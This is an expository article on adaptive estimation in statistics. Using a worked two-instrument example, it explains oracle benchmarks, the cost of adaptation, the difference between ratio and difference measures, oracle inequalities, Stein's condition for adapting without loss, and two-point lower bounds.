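# Adaptive methods that do nearly as well as an oracle, and what adaptation costs

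## Doing well without knowing which assumptions hold

In statistics and machine learning, an adaptive method is a single procedure meant to work under several sets of assumptions about how the data arise, called regimes, when the user does not know which one holds. Researchers compare it with an oracle, the best method a user could choose if they knew the regime, applied to the same noisy data. A good adaptive method does nearly as well as the oracle in every regime. In some problems it can match the oracle exactly, at least in large samples. In others some gap is unavoidable, and that gap is called the cost of adaptation.

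Adaptive methods are needed when an assumption would help if it were true, but we don't know whether it is. A statistician fitting a curve can average over a wider stretch of data if the curve is smooth, but seldom knows how smooth it is. An economist can make an estimate more precise by adding a second data source if its flaws are small, but can't directly see how large they are.

### Two instruments

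Suppose a researcher measures a fixed quantity, θ, once with each of two instruments. The safe instrument has no bias, meaning that its readings average out to θ, and its variance (the average squared distance of the readings from their mean) is 1. The other instrument is more precise, with variance 0.25, but its readings average out to θ + b, where the bias b is unknown and may be zero. The errors of the two instruments are independent and normally distributed.

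An estimator is any rule that turns the two readings into a guess at θ. One estimator is the safe reading alone. Another is a weighted average that puts 0.2 on the safe reading and 0.8 on the precise one. These weights are inversely proportional to the variances, 1 and 0.25, and if b = 0 no other weighted average has a smaller variance. Weighting a reading multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so the average has variance 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. Its bias is 0.8b.

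The risk of an estimator is its average loss under a given truth. With squared error as the loss, risk is the mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The safe reading has risk 1 whatever b is, while the weighted average has risk 0.2 + 0.64b². That is 0.2 if b = 0, 0.84 if b = 1, and 2.76 if b = 2. The two estimators have equal risk when b is about 1.12 in either direction. The weighted average has lower risk when b is closer to zero than that, and the safe reading has lower risk when b is further away.

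One way to choose without knowing b is to use the minimax estimator, the one with the smallest worst-case risk, meaning its largest risk over a stated set of truths. The choice depends heavily on the set. If b could be anything, any fixed weight on the precise instrument, however small, makes the worst-case risk unlimited, so the minimax estimator is the safe reading alone. If the researcher is sure that b lies between −1 and 1, the 0.2 and 0.8 average has a worst-case risk of 0.84, and cutting the weight on the precise instrument from 0.8 to 0.44 lowers it to 0.56. How well the minimax rule does therefore depends on having a good bound on b, which she lacks.

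In this example, each possible bound on the size of b is a regime. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2024) set up the problem this way in *Adapting to Misspecification*, with regimes that run from a bound of zero (the extra assumption is exactly right) to no bound at all. They note that Peter Bickel treated only the two extremes in 1984. Adapting to two regimes is easier than adapting to a continuum, but a method built only for the extremes may lose precision when the bias is moderate.

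If the precise instrument is biased, the model is misspecified, because it assumed that both instruments centre on θ. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) defines misspecification as the data following a distribution other than the one the model implies for the true θ. This definition makes sense only if θ still means something when the model is wrong. In the paper's running example, a randomised trial is meant to measure the average effect of a treatment in some population. The trial may mislead because early participants brought in their friends, or because staff steered the treatment toward people who were already doing badly, but the average effect in the population is still a definite number. A coefficient in an assumed utility function, by contrast, may have no meaning outside the model.

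The researcher can check whether the instruments agree, but one pair of readings provides little evidence about bias. The difference between the readings has mean b and variance 1.25, or a standard deviation of about 1.12. A test at the conventional 5 per cent level would detect bias about 15 per cent of the time when b = 1, and only about 43 per cent of the time when b = 2, where relying on the weighted average is already a serious mistake. More generally, Kaido notes in *Discussion*, a commentary on misspecification in econometrics, that a non-significant test result does not imply a correct model.

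### What the oracle knows

In the example, the oracle knows the size of b but not whether the precise instrument reads high or low. It also does not know θ, since otherwise there would be nothing to estimate. It has the same two readings as the researcher.

For simplicity, suppose the oracle must use a weighted average. If it puts weight w on the precise reading, its risk is (1 − w)² + w²(0.25 + b²), which is smallest when w = 1/(1.25 + b²). The table compares the oracle with the two estimators that ignore b.

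| Size of b | Risk of safe reading | Risk of 0.2/0.8 average | Oracle's weight on precise reading | Oracle's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.76 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1 | 16.20 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The oracle shifts weight away from the precise instrument gradually. Even at b = 2, when that instrument's readings are off by four of its own standard deviations, the oracle still does better by giving it some weight. An oracle not limited to weighted averages would do slightly better than the table shows, though Armstrong and colleagues report that its estimate closely resembles a weighted average.

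The same pattern appears when the "precise instrument" is a regression model fitted to noisy outcomes and the "safe instrument" is the raw outcomes. The oracle in *How useful is a wrong model?* (2026) weights the raw data by the model's squared bias and the model's fit by the variance of the noise. As the bias grows, the oracle's estimate approaches the raw data. This limits the harm a bad model can do, but the raw data are noisy, so even the oracle's estimate is imprecise when the model is badly wrong.

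The oracle knows only the size of b. An oracle that also knew its sign would subtract b from the precise reading, take the 0.2 and 0.8 average, and have risk 0.2 in every row of the table. No real method could stay near that. With b unrestricted, every estimator has a worst-case risk of at least 1, five times the oracle's. The safe reading alone already meets this limit, since its risk is never more than five times the oracle's. Judged against this oracle, the researcher could do no better than to ignore the precise instrument, so the comparison would be correct but of no use to her. Readers therefore need to know what the oracle knew to interpret a claim that a method "performs nearly as well as an oracle".

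An adaptive method for the two instruments would be a single formula, fixed in advance and not using b, whose risk is close to the last column of the table in every row. Its weights must depend on the data, because any constant weight on the precise reading makes the risk grow without limit as b grows. The natural choice is to base them on the difference between the readings, which is a noisy estimate of b. Soft thresholding, a well-known rule of this type, moves the safe estimate toward the precise one by no more than a limited amount.

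### Exposure and waste

The researcher's difficulty is an example of what economists call the tradeoff between robustness and efficiency. A method that relies on a favourable assumption can do badly when the assumption fails, and a method that is safe against failure is less precise than it could be when the assumption holds. Economists call the estimator that relies on the extra assumption restricted (here, the 0.2 and 0.8 average) and the one that does without it unrestricted (here, the safe reading). Armstrong and colleagues give everyday cases, such as whether to add control variables to a regression or allow for measurement error in an explanatory variable.

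The safe reading is admissible, meaning that no other estimator has a risk at least as low for every b and lower for some b. Any method that beats it at b = 0 must therefore do worse than it at some other b. The designer of an adaptive method can control how much worse it does, and at which values of b.

How much adaptation increases risk depends on the problem. Andrews and colleagues consider a case where the precise estimate has variance 1, the robust one has variance 2, and the researcher must choose a number that expresses how much she worries about misspecification. On their worst-case measure, the best single rule they found that avoids this choice had a risk up to about 50 per cent higher than the rule tuned to the right number. Two much simpler rules did nearly as well. They call this encouraging, but grant that whether a 50 per cent increase is acceptable depends on one's priorities.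 With the two instruments, there is more to gain from the precise reading when it can be trusted.

### Rates and constant factors

Claims about adaptation vary in strength, and much of the confusion about them comes from mixing up rates and constant factors. Suppose the researcher takes n readings from each instrument and averages them. The safe average has risk 1/n. If b = 0, the weighted average has risk 0.2/n. Both risks shrink at the same rate, 1/n, but they differ by a constant factor of five, which she could make up by taking five times as many readings for the safe average.

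A difference in rate means that the error shrinks as a different power of n, the number of observations. For example, one might observe a curve with noise at n points and want to estimate its height at one place. If one knows only that the curve's slope is bounded, the best achievable mean squared error shrinks like n to the power −2/3. If one knows that the slope changes at a bounded speed, which makes for a smoother curve, the power is −4/5. Ignoring constants, the first error is about 2.5 times the second at n = 1,000 and about 6.3 times at n = 1,000,000, and the ratio keeps growing, so no fixed multiple of the data makes up for the difference.

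Much of the theory of adaptation concerns rates only. In *Adaptive estimation over anisotropic functional classes via oracle approach*, Lepski (2014) asks whether a single estimator can have a worst-case risk proportional to the minimax risk in every regime as the noise goes to zero. A method could meet this requirement and still have ten times the oracle's risk at every sample size, which is a serious problem for someone who has 200 observations and can't collect more.

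Larger samples don't remove the problem either. With n readings from each instrument, the weighted average has risk 0.2/n + 0.64b², and the second term doesn't shrink if b is fixed and not zero. At n = 100 and b = 1 the risk is 0.642, against 0.01 for the safe average. But with 100 readings the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only 0.11, so a bias of 1 is obvious and nobody would choose the weighted average. The troublesome biases are now those near 0.1, and for them the table above applies again, with every b divided by 10 and every risk by 100. Econometricians therefore pay special attention to local misspecification, in which the bias is about the same size as the sampling noise. Kaido contrasts it with global misspecification, in which the bias stays fixed as the sample grows.

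### Where the question came from

Charles Stein asked in 1956 when a quantity can be estimated equally well without knowing a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the data but is of no interest in itself. In the best-known case, which van der Vaart and Wellner (2021) describe in *Stein 1956*, the distribution is symmetric, and not knowing its shape should make its centre no harder to estimate in large samples. Later statisticians constructed estimators that achieve this. Lepskiĭ (1990), in *A problem of adaptive estimation in Gaussian white noise*, studied curves of unknown smoothness and found that not knowing the smoothness can make estimates less accurate. Lepski and Spokoiny (1997) explain in *Optimal Pointwise Adaptive Methods in Nonparametric Estimation* that estimating a curve at a single point without knowing its smoothness increases the error by a logarithmic factor. The word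 "oracle" comes from David Donoho and Iain Johnstone's work of 1994, where the oracle reveals the best way to tune the chosen method but not the curve itself.

The same question arises for a forecaster who chooses step by step and is judged by regret, the total loss minus that of the best option in some comparison set. It also arises for a learner who sees only the reward of the action it picked and relies on a model to guess the others. For this learner, *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* introduces algorithms whose performance should decline only gradually as the model's error grows, even though the size of that error is unknown.

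## Writing down the comparison with the oracle

Anyone who claims that a method does nearly as well as an oracle has to state how much the oracle knows, how to measure the gap, which regimes count, and what task both perform. Changing any of these can reverse the conclusion about the method.

### How much the oracle knows

An oracle that knew θ exactly and could use any estimator would ignore the readings, answer θ and make no error. For the comparison to be useful, the oracle must have either fewer methods to choose from or less knowledge.

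Johnstone's (1998) *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation* limits the oracle to a fixed list of estimators. The oracle picks the one with the lowest risk at the actual truth, and Johnstone calls that risk the ideal risk. The oracle for the two instruments is of this kind, since it knows the size of b but has to use a weighted average. The comparison depends heavily on which estimators are allowed. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Misspecified Linear Models*, the oracle is the member of a family that one could find with unlimited data, such as the straight line closest to a curve. This oracle has no noise to deal with, so its risk is zero if the truth is a straight line. If the truth is strongly curved, its risk is large, and a method can match it and still be far from the truth.

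The alternative is to tell the oracle only the regime, then judge both the oracle and the adaptive method by their worst case within it. The oracle of Armstrong and colleagues knows only a bound B on the size of b, and it may use any estimator. Always answering 7 doesn't help it, because θ could be any number. This oracle's estimate is close to a weighted average, so the simple formula for the two instruments approximates it well.

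A real method can beat an oracle of this kind at some parameter values. Suppose the oracle knows that b lies between −1 and 1 and puts weight 0.44 on the precise reading. If b is 0, the oracle's risk is 0.36, while the average with weights 0.2 and 0.8 has risk 0.20. At b = 1, the worst case for both, the average's risk is about 1.5 times the oracle's. A simulation run only at b = 0 would not show this.

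### Ratios and differences

Suppose the researcher has narrowed her choice to the safe reading and the plain average of the two instruments. The plain average has variance 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125 and bias 0.5b, so its risk is 0.3125 + 0.25b². The safe reading's risk is 1, and the oracle's is (0.25 + b²)/(1.25 + b²).

| Size of b | Oracle's risk | Plain average: risk | Plain average: ratio to oracle | Plain average: difference from oracle | Safe reading: ratio to oracle | Safe reading: difference from oracle |
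|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 0.11 | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 4.31 | 4.58 | 3.37 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

If the researcher is sure that b is no larger than 2 in size, the plain average is better on both measures. Its largest ratio is 1.62, against 5 for the safe reading, and its largest difference is 0.50, against 0.80. If b could be as large as 4, the plain average is still slightly better on the ratio, 4.58 against 5, but much worse on the difference, 3.37 against 0.80. If b has no limit, the plain average is worse on both. The safe reading becomes better on the difference when the largest possible b passes about 2.3, and on the ratio when it passes about 4.2.

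The measures disagree because a ratio gives most weight to regimes where the oracle does very well, here small b, while a difference gives most weight to regimes where errors are large. If squared errors translate directly into money, the difference is the money lost. The ratio has the practical advantage that it doesn't depend on units, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, whereas switching from metres to millimetres multiplies every difference in squared error by a million. It also doesn't shrink just because there are more data. With n readings from each instrument and b = 0, the difference between the safe average and the oracle falls to zero as 0.8/n, while the ratio stays at five.

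The ratio of a method's risk to the oracle's is uninformative when the oracle's risk is zero. Johnstone's survey includes the example of the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks noisy readings toward zero by a factor calculated from the data. Suppose there are 100 unknown quantities and one reading of each, with noise variance 1, so the raw readings have a total risk of 100. The oracle knows the best single shrinkage factor, and the James–Stein estimator's risk exceeds the oracle's by at most 2. If the squares of the true values add up to 100, the oracle's risk is 50 and the estimator's is at most 52. If all the true values are zero, the oracle shrinks everything to zero and makes no error, while the estimator's risk is at most 2. The ratio is then infinite or meaningless, even though the estimator has removed at least 98 per cent of the error.

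*The Cost of Adaptivity* (Shihab and Habib, 2026) keeps the ratio for regimes where the oracle's risk is above zero and requires a difference elsewhere. It rules out adding an arbitrary constant to the oracle's risk to keep the ratio finite. Johnstone does add a constant in his result on soft thresholding, which takes a list of n readings, sets the small ones to zero and moves the rest toward zero. The oracle knows which readings to keep. With noise variance 1, the estimator's risk is at most (2 log n + 1) times the sum of the oracle's risk and 1. For n = 1,000, the factor is 14.8. If five true values are large and the other 995 are zero, the oracle's risk is 5, so the bound is 14.8 × 6, or about 89, compared with a risk of 1,000 for the raw readings. The added 1 matters little here, but if the oracle's risk were 0.01, the added 1 would account for nearly all of the bound.

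### The cost of adaptation

The cost of adaptation can now be defined precisely. For a regime in which b is at most B in size, let R*(B) be the oracle's risk, which is the minimax risk in that regime. Let R(B, δ) be the worst-case risk in the same regime of an estimator δ that does not use B. Then:

cost of adaptation = the smallest value, over all estimators δ, of the largest value, over all regimes B, of R(B, δ) / R*(B).

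For each estimator, we divide its worst-case risk by the oracle's in each regime and keep the largest ratio. The cost of adaptation is the smallest value of this largest ratio that any estimator can achieve. A cost of 1.3 means that a single method can stay within 30 per cent of the oracle's risk in every regime, and that no method can guarantee less. Strictly, the smallest and largest values are limits that may not be reached exactly. For the two instruments the cost is at most 5, because the safe reading never has more than five times the oracle's risk.

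Armstrong and colleagues call this quantity the loss of efficiency under adaptation, a term they take from Alexandre Tsybakov's 1998 work. They call the ratio for a single estimator and regime the adaptation regret. This name can mislead because regret in sequential problems is a difference.

Shihab and Habib define the cost of adaptation for any problem with an unknown background quantity, such as the smoothness of a curve or the scale of the losses. All the possible truths that share one value of this quantity form a "slice", their word for a regime. Within each slice, they divide the adaptive method's worst-case risk by the oracle's smallest worst-case risk. They then take the largest ratio across slices and call the result slice-normalized. The order matters. If the researcher took the worst case over all values of b first and divided afterwards, the safe reading would score a perfect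 1, because it is the minimax estimator when b is unlimited, even though it compares badly with the oracle when b = 0.

Shihab and Habib prove that the cost can't be less than 1, because the oracle can use any method the adaptive side can. A measured ratio below 1 means only that the experiment used an easier truth than the worst one in the regime.

The calculation is simpler when the regimes are nested, as bounds on b are. Suppose a method is allowed any b up to 3 and does worst at b = 2. An oracle that knows the tighter bound of 2 has a risk no higher than one that knows only the bound of 3, so the method compares at least as badly with it. Armstrong and colleagues use this argument to show that one need only compare the method's risk at each b with the risk of the oracle whose bound is exactly the size of that b. It is therefore enough to read the table row by row.

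Adding regimes can raise the cost but never lower it. Chakraborty and Maity (2026) give an example in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*. A researcher wants to estimate d numbers for one population, has n₀ observations from it, and can borrow data from other populations that may differ from it by unknown amounts. With one other population, the cost of not knowing the difference is at most a logarithmic factor. With two, each supplying n observations, the cost is proportional to n/(d × n₀) once that ratio exceeds 1. For 10 numbers, 100 observations of the target population and 100,000 from each of the others, the ratio is 100. The cost is higher with two because the researcher doesn't know which is closer to the target. If she knows, the cost is again at most a logarithmic factor.

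Chakraborty and Maity count a method as adaptive if its ratio stays below some constant, and regard logarithmic growth as usually acceptable. They also divide by a formula that matches the oracle's risk only up to a constant factor. Their result therefore shows how fast the ratio grows, but when it gives a value of 100, the actual ratio could be several times higher or lower. Armstrong and colleagues compute the ratio itself, to the nearest per cent. Johnstone's survey has results of both kinds, some where the ratio tends to 1 as the noise shrinks and others where it may grow logarithmically.

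### The same contract for both sides

The oracle should differ from the adaptive method only in what it knows. Shihab and Habib call this the comparison contract. Both must face the same set of possible truths, use the same data, be judged by the same loss, run for the same length of time and meet the same validity requirement. A comparison breaks the contract if, for example, the oracle's confidence interval needs to be right only at one time fixed in advance, while the adaptive method's intervals must be right at every time the analyst might look. The second task is harder even with the oracle's knowledge, so the extra width it requires is not a cost of adaptation.

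Even when the adaptive method and the oracle must meet the same kind of guarantee, the choice of guarantee affects how much adaptation increases the error. *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon and Hinder, 2024) studies algorithms that minimise an average loss by taking many small steps, each based on a random sample. Choosing a good step size requires knowing how far the starting point is from the best solution and how large the gradients (the slopes that guide the steps) can be. The paper's "price of adaptivity" is the same worst-case ratio. If the gradient bound is known but the distance is known only to within a factor ρ, the ratio for average error grows at least like the square root of log ρ, which is about 3.7 when ρ is a million. For median error, some methods have a ratio that grows only like the logarithm of log ρ. Adaptation therefore increases the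 error less for a user who cares about the typical run than for one who cares about the average, which includes rare runs with very large errors.

The price of adaptivity is much higher if both quantities are uncertain. Carmon and Hinder show that if only the average squared size of the gradients is bounded, and the run is long enough, this price is at least proportional to the smaller of the two uncertainty factors. If both quantities are known only to within a factor of 1,000, the price is at least on the order of 1,000. The proof uses problems in which the important information appears only in rare samples that the algorithm may never see.

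Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder (2026), in *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail*, avoid this result by changing the problem. They assume that each loss comes from feeding a model's output into a loss function, as in most machine learning. Their method finds a good set of model weights, then limits the model's output whenever it differs too much from that of a fixed reference model. The price of adaptivity then grows only logarithmically with the uncertainty. The earlier result still holds for methods that must return only weights and can't alter the model's output in use. Any stated price of adaptivity for this problem should therefore specify whether the method may alter that output.

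### Oracle inequalities

Many theorems about adaptive methods take the form of an oracle inequality, which bounds the method's risk directly and does not give the smallest cost that any method could achieve. Lecué and Mendelson (2012), in *General nonexact oracle inequalities for classes with a subexponential envelope*, write the general form as follows:

method's risk ≤ (1 + ε) × (lowest risk in the list) + remainder.

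Here ε ≥ 0, and the remainder shrinks to zero as the number of observations grows. The inequality can hold on average or with high probability. It is called exact, or sharp, if ε = 0 and nonexact if ε > 0. Because it combines a ratio with a difference, a small value of one doesn't guarantee a small value of the other.

Suppose someone has 100 prediction rules and 10,000 observations, and picks the rule with the smallest average squared error on those observations. Lecué and Mendelson explain that, for bounded data, this procedure satisfies a nonexact inequality with a remainder proportional to (log M)/(εn), where M is the number of rules. For an exact inequality, the remainder can't in general shrink faster than the square root of (log M)/n. Leaving out the constants, the remainder is about 0.005 for the nonexact inequality with ε = 0.1 and about 0.021 for the exact one. If the best rule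 has risk 0.01, the nonexact bound is 0.016 and the exact bound is 0.031. If its risk is 0.5, the bounds are 0.555 and 0.521. Both bounds apply to the same procedure, and the nonexact one is tighter only when the best rule's risk is below about 0.17.

An exact inequality also bounds how far the chosen rule is from the true relationship. The squared error of a prediction includes noise that no rule can remove, and if ε = 0, this noise cancels when we subtract it from both sides. If ε = 0.1 and the noise variance is 1, the subtraction leaves an extra 0.1 that doesn't shrink with more observations. A nonexact inequality can therefore guarantee good predictions without guaranteeing a good estimate of the true relationship.

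The strength of a sharp inequality also depends on the loss. *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression* (2015) points out that a sharp inequality for squared error is stronger than one for the error itself. For example, if the oracle's error is 1 and the remainder is 0.1, the method's error is at most 1.1, so its squared error is at most 1.21. A sharp inequality for squared error with the matching remainder, 0.1² = 0.01, would limit the squared error to 1.01.

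The comparison also depends on whether the oracle chooses before or after seeing the data. *Adaptive density estimation for stationary processes* (2009) distinguishes the best fixed choice of model from the best choice for each sample, which is a harder benchmark. Suppose two methods each have a squared error of 0 or 2 with equal chance, independently of each other. Each has a risk of 1, but an oracle that picks the better one for each sample has a risk of only 0.5, because its error is 2 only when both methods have an error of 2.

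Jianqing Fan and Runze Li introduced the term "oracle property" in 2001 for regression methods that set some coefficients to zero. A method has the property if, as the sample grows, the probability that it correctly identifies which coefficients are zero tends to 1, and its estimates of the others behave as though it had known the zeros from the start. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, warn that the property is not an oracle inequality, despite its name. It holds for each fixed truth separately, and the sample size needed can be arbitrarily large for some truths. Johnstone's inequalities hold for every truth at every sample size they cover, so a user with 200 observations can calculate a bound from them. The oracle property gives no such bound, and Leeb and Pötscher show that the worst-case risk of a method that has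 it can be very high.

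## Finding out whether ignorance of the regime must cost anything

A researcher can often find out before designing an adaptive method whether it must do worse than an oracle that knows the regime. The method can match the oracle, or nearly match it, if the unknown quantity only rescales the problem, or if she can learn that quantity without losing information about what she wants to estimate. It will do worse if two regimes produce data that are hard to tell apart but call for different answers. Some problems fit neither description, and for those she has to calculate the loss directly.

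### Unknown scale

Suppose the researcher has ten readings from a normal distribution and knows neither its mean nor its standard deviation, σ. If she only wants to estimate the mean, not knowing σ doesn't make her estimate any worse, because an oracle that knew σ would also report the average of the readings.

Not knowing σ makes her confidence interval a little longer on average. The oracle's 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × σ/√10 on either side of the average. She has to replace σ with s, the standard deviation of her ten readings. If she kept the multiplier at 1.96, her interval would miss the true mean about 8 per cent of the time, because s is sometimes much too small. A multiplier of 2.26 restores 95 per cent coverage, and her interval is then about 12 per cent longer than the oracle's on average. With 30 readings the multiplier is 2.05, and with 100 it is 1.98, so the extra length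 vanishes as the number of readings grows.

One multiplier works for every σ because a change in σ is only a change of units. Multiplying every reading by 5 makes both the error of the average and s five times as large, so their ratio stays the same.

Shihab and Habib turn this into a general theorem. Suppose that moving from one regime to another matches up both the possible truths and the oracle's methods one to one, and multiplies every risk by the same number, a. The oracle's risk is then also multiplied by a. If the same is true of the risk of a single method that doesn't use the regime, and that method is within a factor K of the oracle in one regime, it is within K in all of them, because a cancels from the ratio. In the example, if the loss is the average length of a 95 per cent interval, K is 1.12. The same argument applies to an online learning method that isn't given the scale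 of its losses.

The argument fails if something else in the problem has a fixed size. With the safe and precise instruments, doubling every reading doubles both the bias b and the noise. It can't produce a regime with twice the bias and the same noise, so the theorem doesn't apply. The argument also fails for the ten readings if the researcher knows that the mean lies between −1 and 1, since that range doesn't grow with σ.

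### Unknown shape

An adaptive method can do as well as an oracle even when the unknown is a whole curve. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the centre, θ, of a symmetric distribution without knowing its shape. If the distribution is normal with variance 1, the average of n readings has variance 1/n and their median about 1.57/n. If it is a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has a sharp peak and longer tails, the average has variance 2/n and the median about 1/n. An oracle that knew the shape would use the average in the first case and the median in the second. By Stein's 1956 argument, a single method should be able to match the oracle in both cases, given enough data.

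The argument uses the score for θ, which measures how fast the logarithm of a reading's probability density changes as θ changes. The Fisher information I is the average of the squared score, and in large samples the smallest variance an estimator can reliably achieve is 1/(nI). If the score for θ is correlated with the score for a nuisance parameter, changing the nuisance parameter has partly the same effect on the density as changing θ, so some of the information about θ is lost. With a single nuisance parameter, the fraction lost is the squared correlation.

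For the safe and precise instruments, the nuisance parameter is b. An oracle that knew b, including its sign, would have information of 5 about θ, which corresponds to its risk of 0.2. The squared correlation between the scores for θ and b is 0.8, so not knowing b reduces the information to 1, the same as in the safe reading alone.

Stein's condition for adapting without loss is that the score for θ be uncorrelated with (orthogonal to) the score of every nuisance parameter. Van der Vaart and Wellner show why the centre of a symmetric distribution meets this condition. Moving the centre to the right raises the density on the right and lowers it on the left, and its logarithm changes by equal and opposite amounts at equal distances from the centre. Changing one symmetric shape into another has the same effect on both sides. The product of the two scores therefore averages to zero, because the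 left side cancels the right, and so the scores are uncorrelated.

Fortunati (2026), in *The Symmetric Location Problem*, derives the same result by subtracting from the score for θ everything that a change of shape could imitate. For a symmetric distribution, that part is the average of the score at a reading and at its mirror image across the centre. The two values cancel, so there is nothing to subtract. Fortunati warns that problems with an unknown function don't generally have this property.

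Symmetry is essential here. Gupta, Lee and Price (2023) note in *Finite-Sample Symmetric Mean Estimation with Fisher Information Rate* that when the shape of a distribution is completely unknown, an estimator of its mean can't in general have lower variance than the plain average, although an oracle that knew the shape often could.

Stein's condition is necessary for adaptation without loss of precision, but it doesn't supply a method. Bickel (1982), in *On Adaptive Estimation*, simplified the condition, added others that guarantee a method exists, and built the estimators. Wellner (2014), in *Introduction to Four Papers on Semiparametric and Nonparametric Estimation*, explains that the main added condition is being able to estimate the efficient influence function, which gives how far each reading should move the estimate, accurately as the sample grows. Bickel checked this condition for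 the centre of a symmetric distribution, for regression with symmetric errors, for regression with a constant term and errors of any shape, and for the centre and covariance of elliptical distributions, a family that includes the multivariate normal. Anton Schick and Chris Klaassen later found conditions, only slightly stronger than Bickel's, that are necessary and sufficient.

The researcher can build such an estimator for the symmetric case by starting with a rough estimate of the centre, such as the median. She estimates the shape from the readings' distances to it, then uses that shape to correct the rough estimate once. Van der Vaart and Wellner point out that choosing how much to smooth the estimated shape is as tricky in practice as it was in the 1950s. Stein wrote that his procedure was not efficient at the sample sizes likely to occur in practice.

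### Unknown shape in a finite sample

Stein's condition concerns what is possible as the sample grows without limit, so someone with a fixed number of readings needs a different guarantee. The choice of method can matter a great deal. With 10,000 readings drawn uniformly between θ − 1 and θ + 1, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.0058. The midrange, which is halfway between the smallest and largest readings, has a standard deviation of about 0.00014, or 41 times less. If the readings are instead normal with standard deviation 1, the midrange is worse, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 against 0.01 for the average.

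*Instance-Optimal Adaptive Location Estimation via Multiscale Mid-Summaries* (Wang and Gao, 2026) gives a single method whose error is within a constant factor of the oracle's for every symmetric log-concave shape. These are the symmetric shapes whose log density never curves upward, such as the normal, Laplace and uniform distributions. The method finds the midpoint between the k-th smallest and k-th largest readings, for values of k that double each time, and takes a weighted average of these midpoints. It uses part of the sample to estimate which midpoints vary least and gives those the most weight. The average, median and midrange are also weighted averages of such midpoints, but their weights are fixed. The guarantee holds in finite samples, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

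For a wider class of shapes, not knowing the shape can reduce accuracy much more. Compton and Valiant (2025), in *Attainability of Two-Point Testing Rates for Finite-Sample Location Estimation*, study symmetric distributions with a single peak whose density falls away from the centre in small steps. An oracle that knows the width of the steps can use them to locate the centre precisely. To a researcher who doesn't know the width, the data look like a sample from a smooth triangular distribution. Compton and Valiant prove that no single method comes within a logarithmic factor of the accuracy the oracle can nearly reach on every such shape. For any given shape, a large enough sample would reveal the steps, so the loss can vanish in the limit, but at every large sample size there are shapes whose steps are too fine to find.

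Gupta and colleagues obtain a finite-sample guarantee for every symmetric shape. Their benchmark is the Fisher information of a slightly blurred version of the distribution, with less blurring as n grows. Blurring hides fine details, such as narrow steps, so the benchmark is less demanding for distributions that have them.

### Similar data that call for different answers

Now suppose that two instruments each have a standard deviation of 0.1. One has no bias and the other has a bias of up to 1 in either direction, but the researcher doesn't know which is which. The oracle knows which one is unbiased and can use it, so its risk is at most 0.01.

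Suppose the first instrument's readings centre on 0 and the second's on 1. Either θ is 0 and the second instrument reads too high by 1, or θ is 1 and the first reads too low by 1. Both cases produce the same distribution of data, so not knowing the regime must make the estimate less accurate. We can work out the minimum loss of accuracy in four steps.

1. Count an answer below 0.5 as right under the first truth and an answer above 0.5 as right under the second. No answer is right under both.
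2. Let TV be the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two truths give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Under the first truth, the chance of a wrong answer is at least the chance of an answer above 0.5. That is at least the chance of such an answer under the second truth, minus TV. The two chances of being wrong therefore add up to at least 1 − TV.
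3. A wrong answer is off by at least 0.5, so its squared error is at least 0.25. The risk under each truth is therefore at least 0.25 times the chance of being wrong.
4. If the method's risk is never more than C times the oracle's 0.01, its chance of being wrong under each truth is at most 0.01C/0.25 = 0.04C. Adding the two gives 0.08C ≥ 1 − TV.

Here TV is 0, so C is at least 12.5. The true cost is higher. The best the researcher can do when both truths are possible is to answer near 0.5, which has a risk of about 0.25, or 25 times the oracle's. Shihab and Habib give the general form of the bound:

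cost of adaptation ≥ (1 − TV) / (R₀/D₀ + R₁/D₁).

R₀ and R₁ are the oracle's risks in the two regimes, and D₀ and D₁ are the smallest losses from a wrong answer in those regimes.

Extra evidence about the regime lowers the bound. Suppose the researcher also has a normal reading with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 under the first truth and 1 under the second. Then TV is about 0.38 and the bound falls to 7.7.

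The bound is useful only if the oracle's risk is small in both regimes compared with the loss from a wrong answer. If the oracle's risk in one regime is about as large as that loss, the bound falls to 1 or below, and the researcher learns nothing from it.

### Very small error at one truth

A different bound works when the oracle is much more accurate in one regime than in the other. It shows that a method with very small error at one truth must have large error at another truth nearby.

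Let r₀ and r₁ be the method's root mean squared errors (the square roots of its risks) at the two truths, and let Δ be the distance between the correct answers θ₀ and θ₁. The likelihood ratio L is the density of the observed data under the second truth divided by their density under the first.

1. Under the second truth, Δ is at most the average distance from the estimate to θ₁ plus the size of the average gap between the estimate and θ₀.
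2. The first of these is at most r₁, because an average error is never larger than the root mean squared error.
3. For the second, averaging under the second truth is the same as averaging under the first truth after multiplying by L. The average gap is therefore the average of (estimate − θ₀) × L under the first truth.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. This gives r₀ × I, where I is the root mean square of L under the first truth.

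So Δ ≤ r₁ + r₀ × I, and therefore

r₁ ≥ Δ − r₀ × I.

Brown and Low (1996), in *A Constrained Risk Inequality with Applications to Nonparametric Functional Estimation*, proved this bound for squared error.

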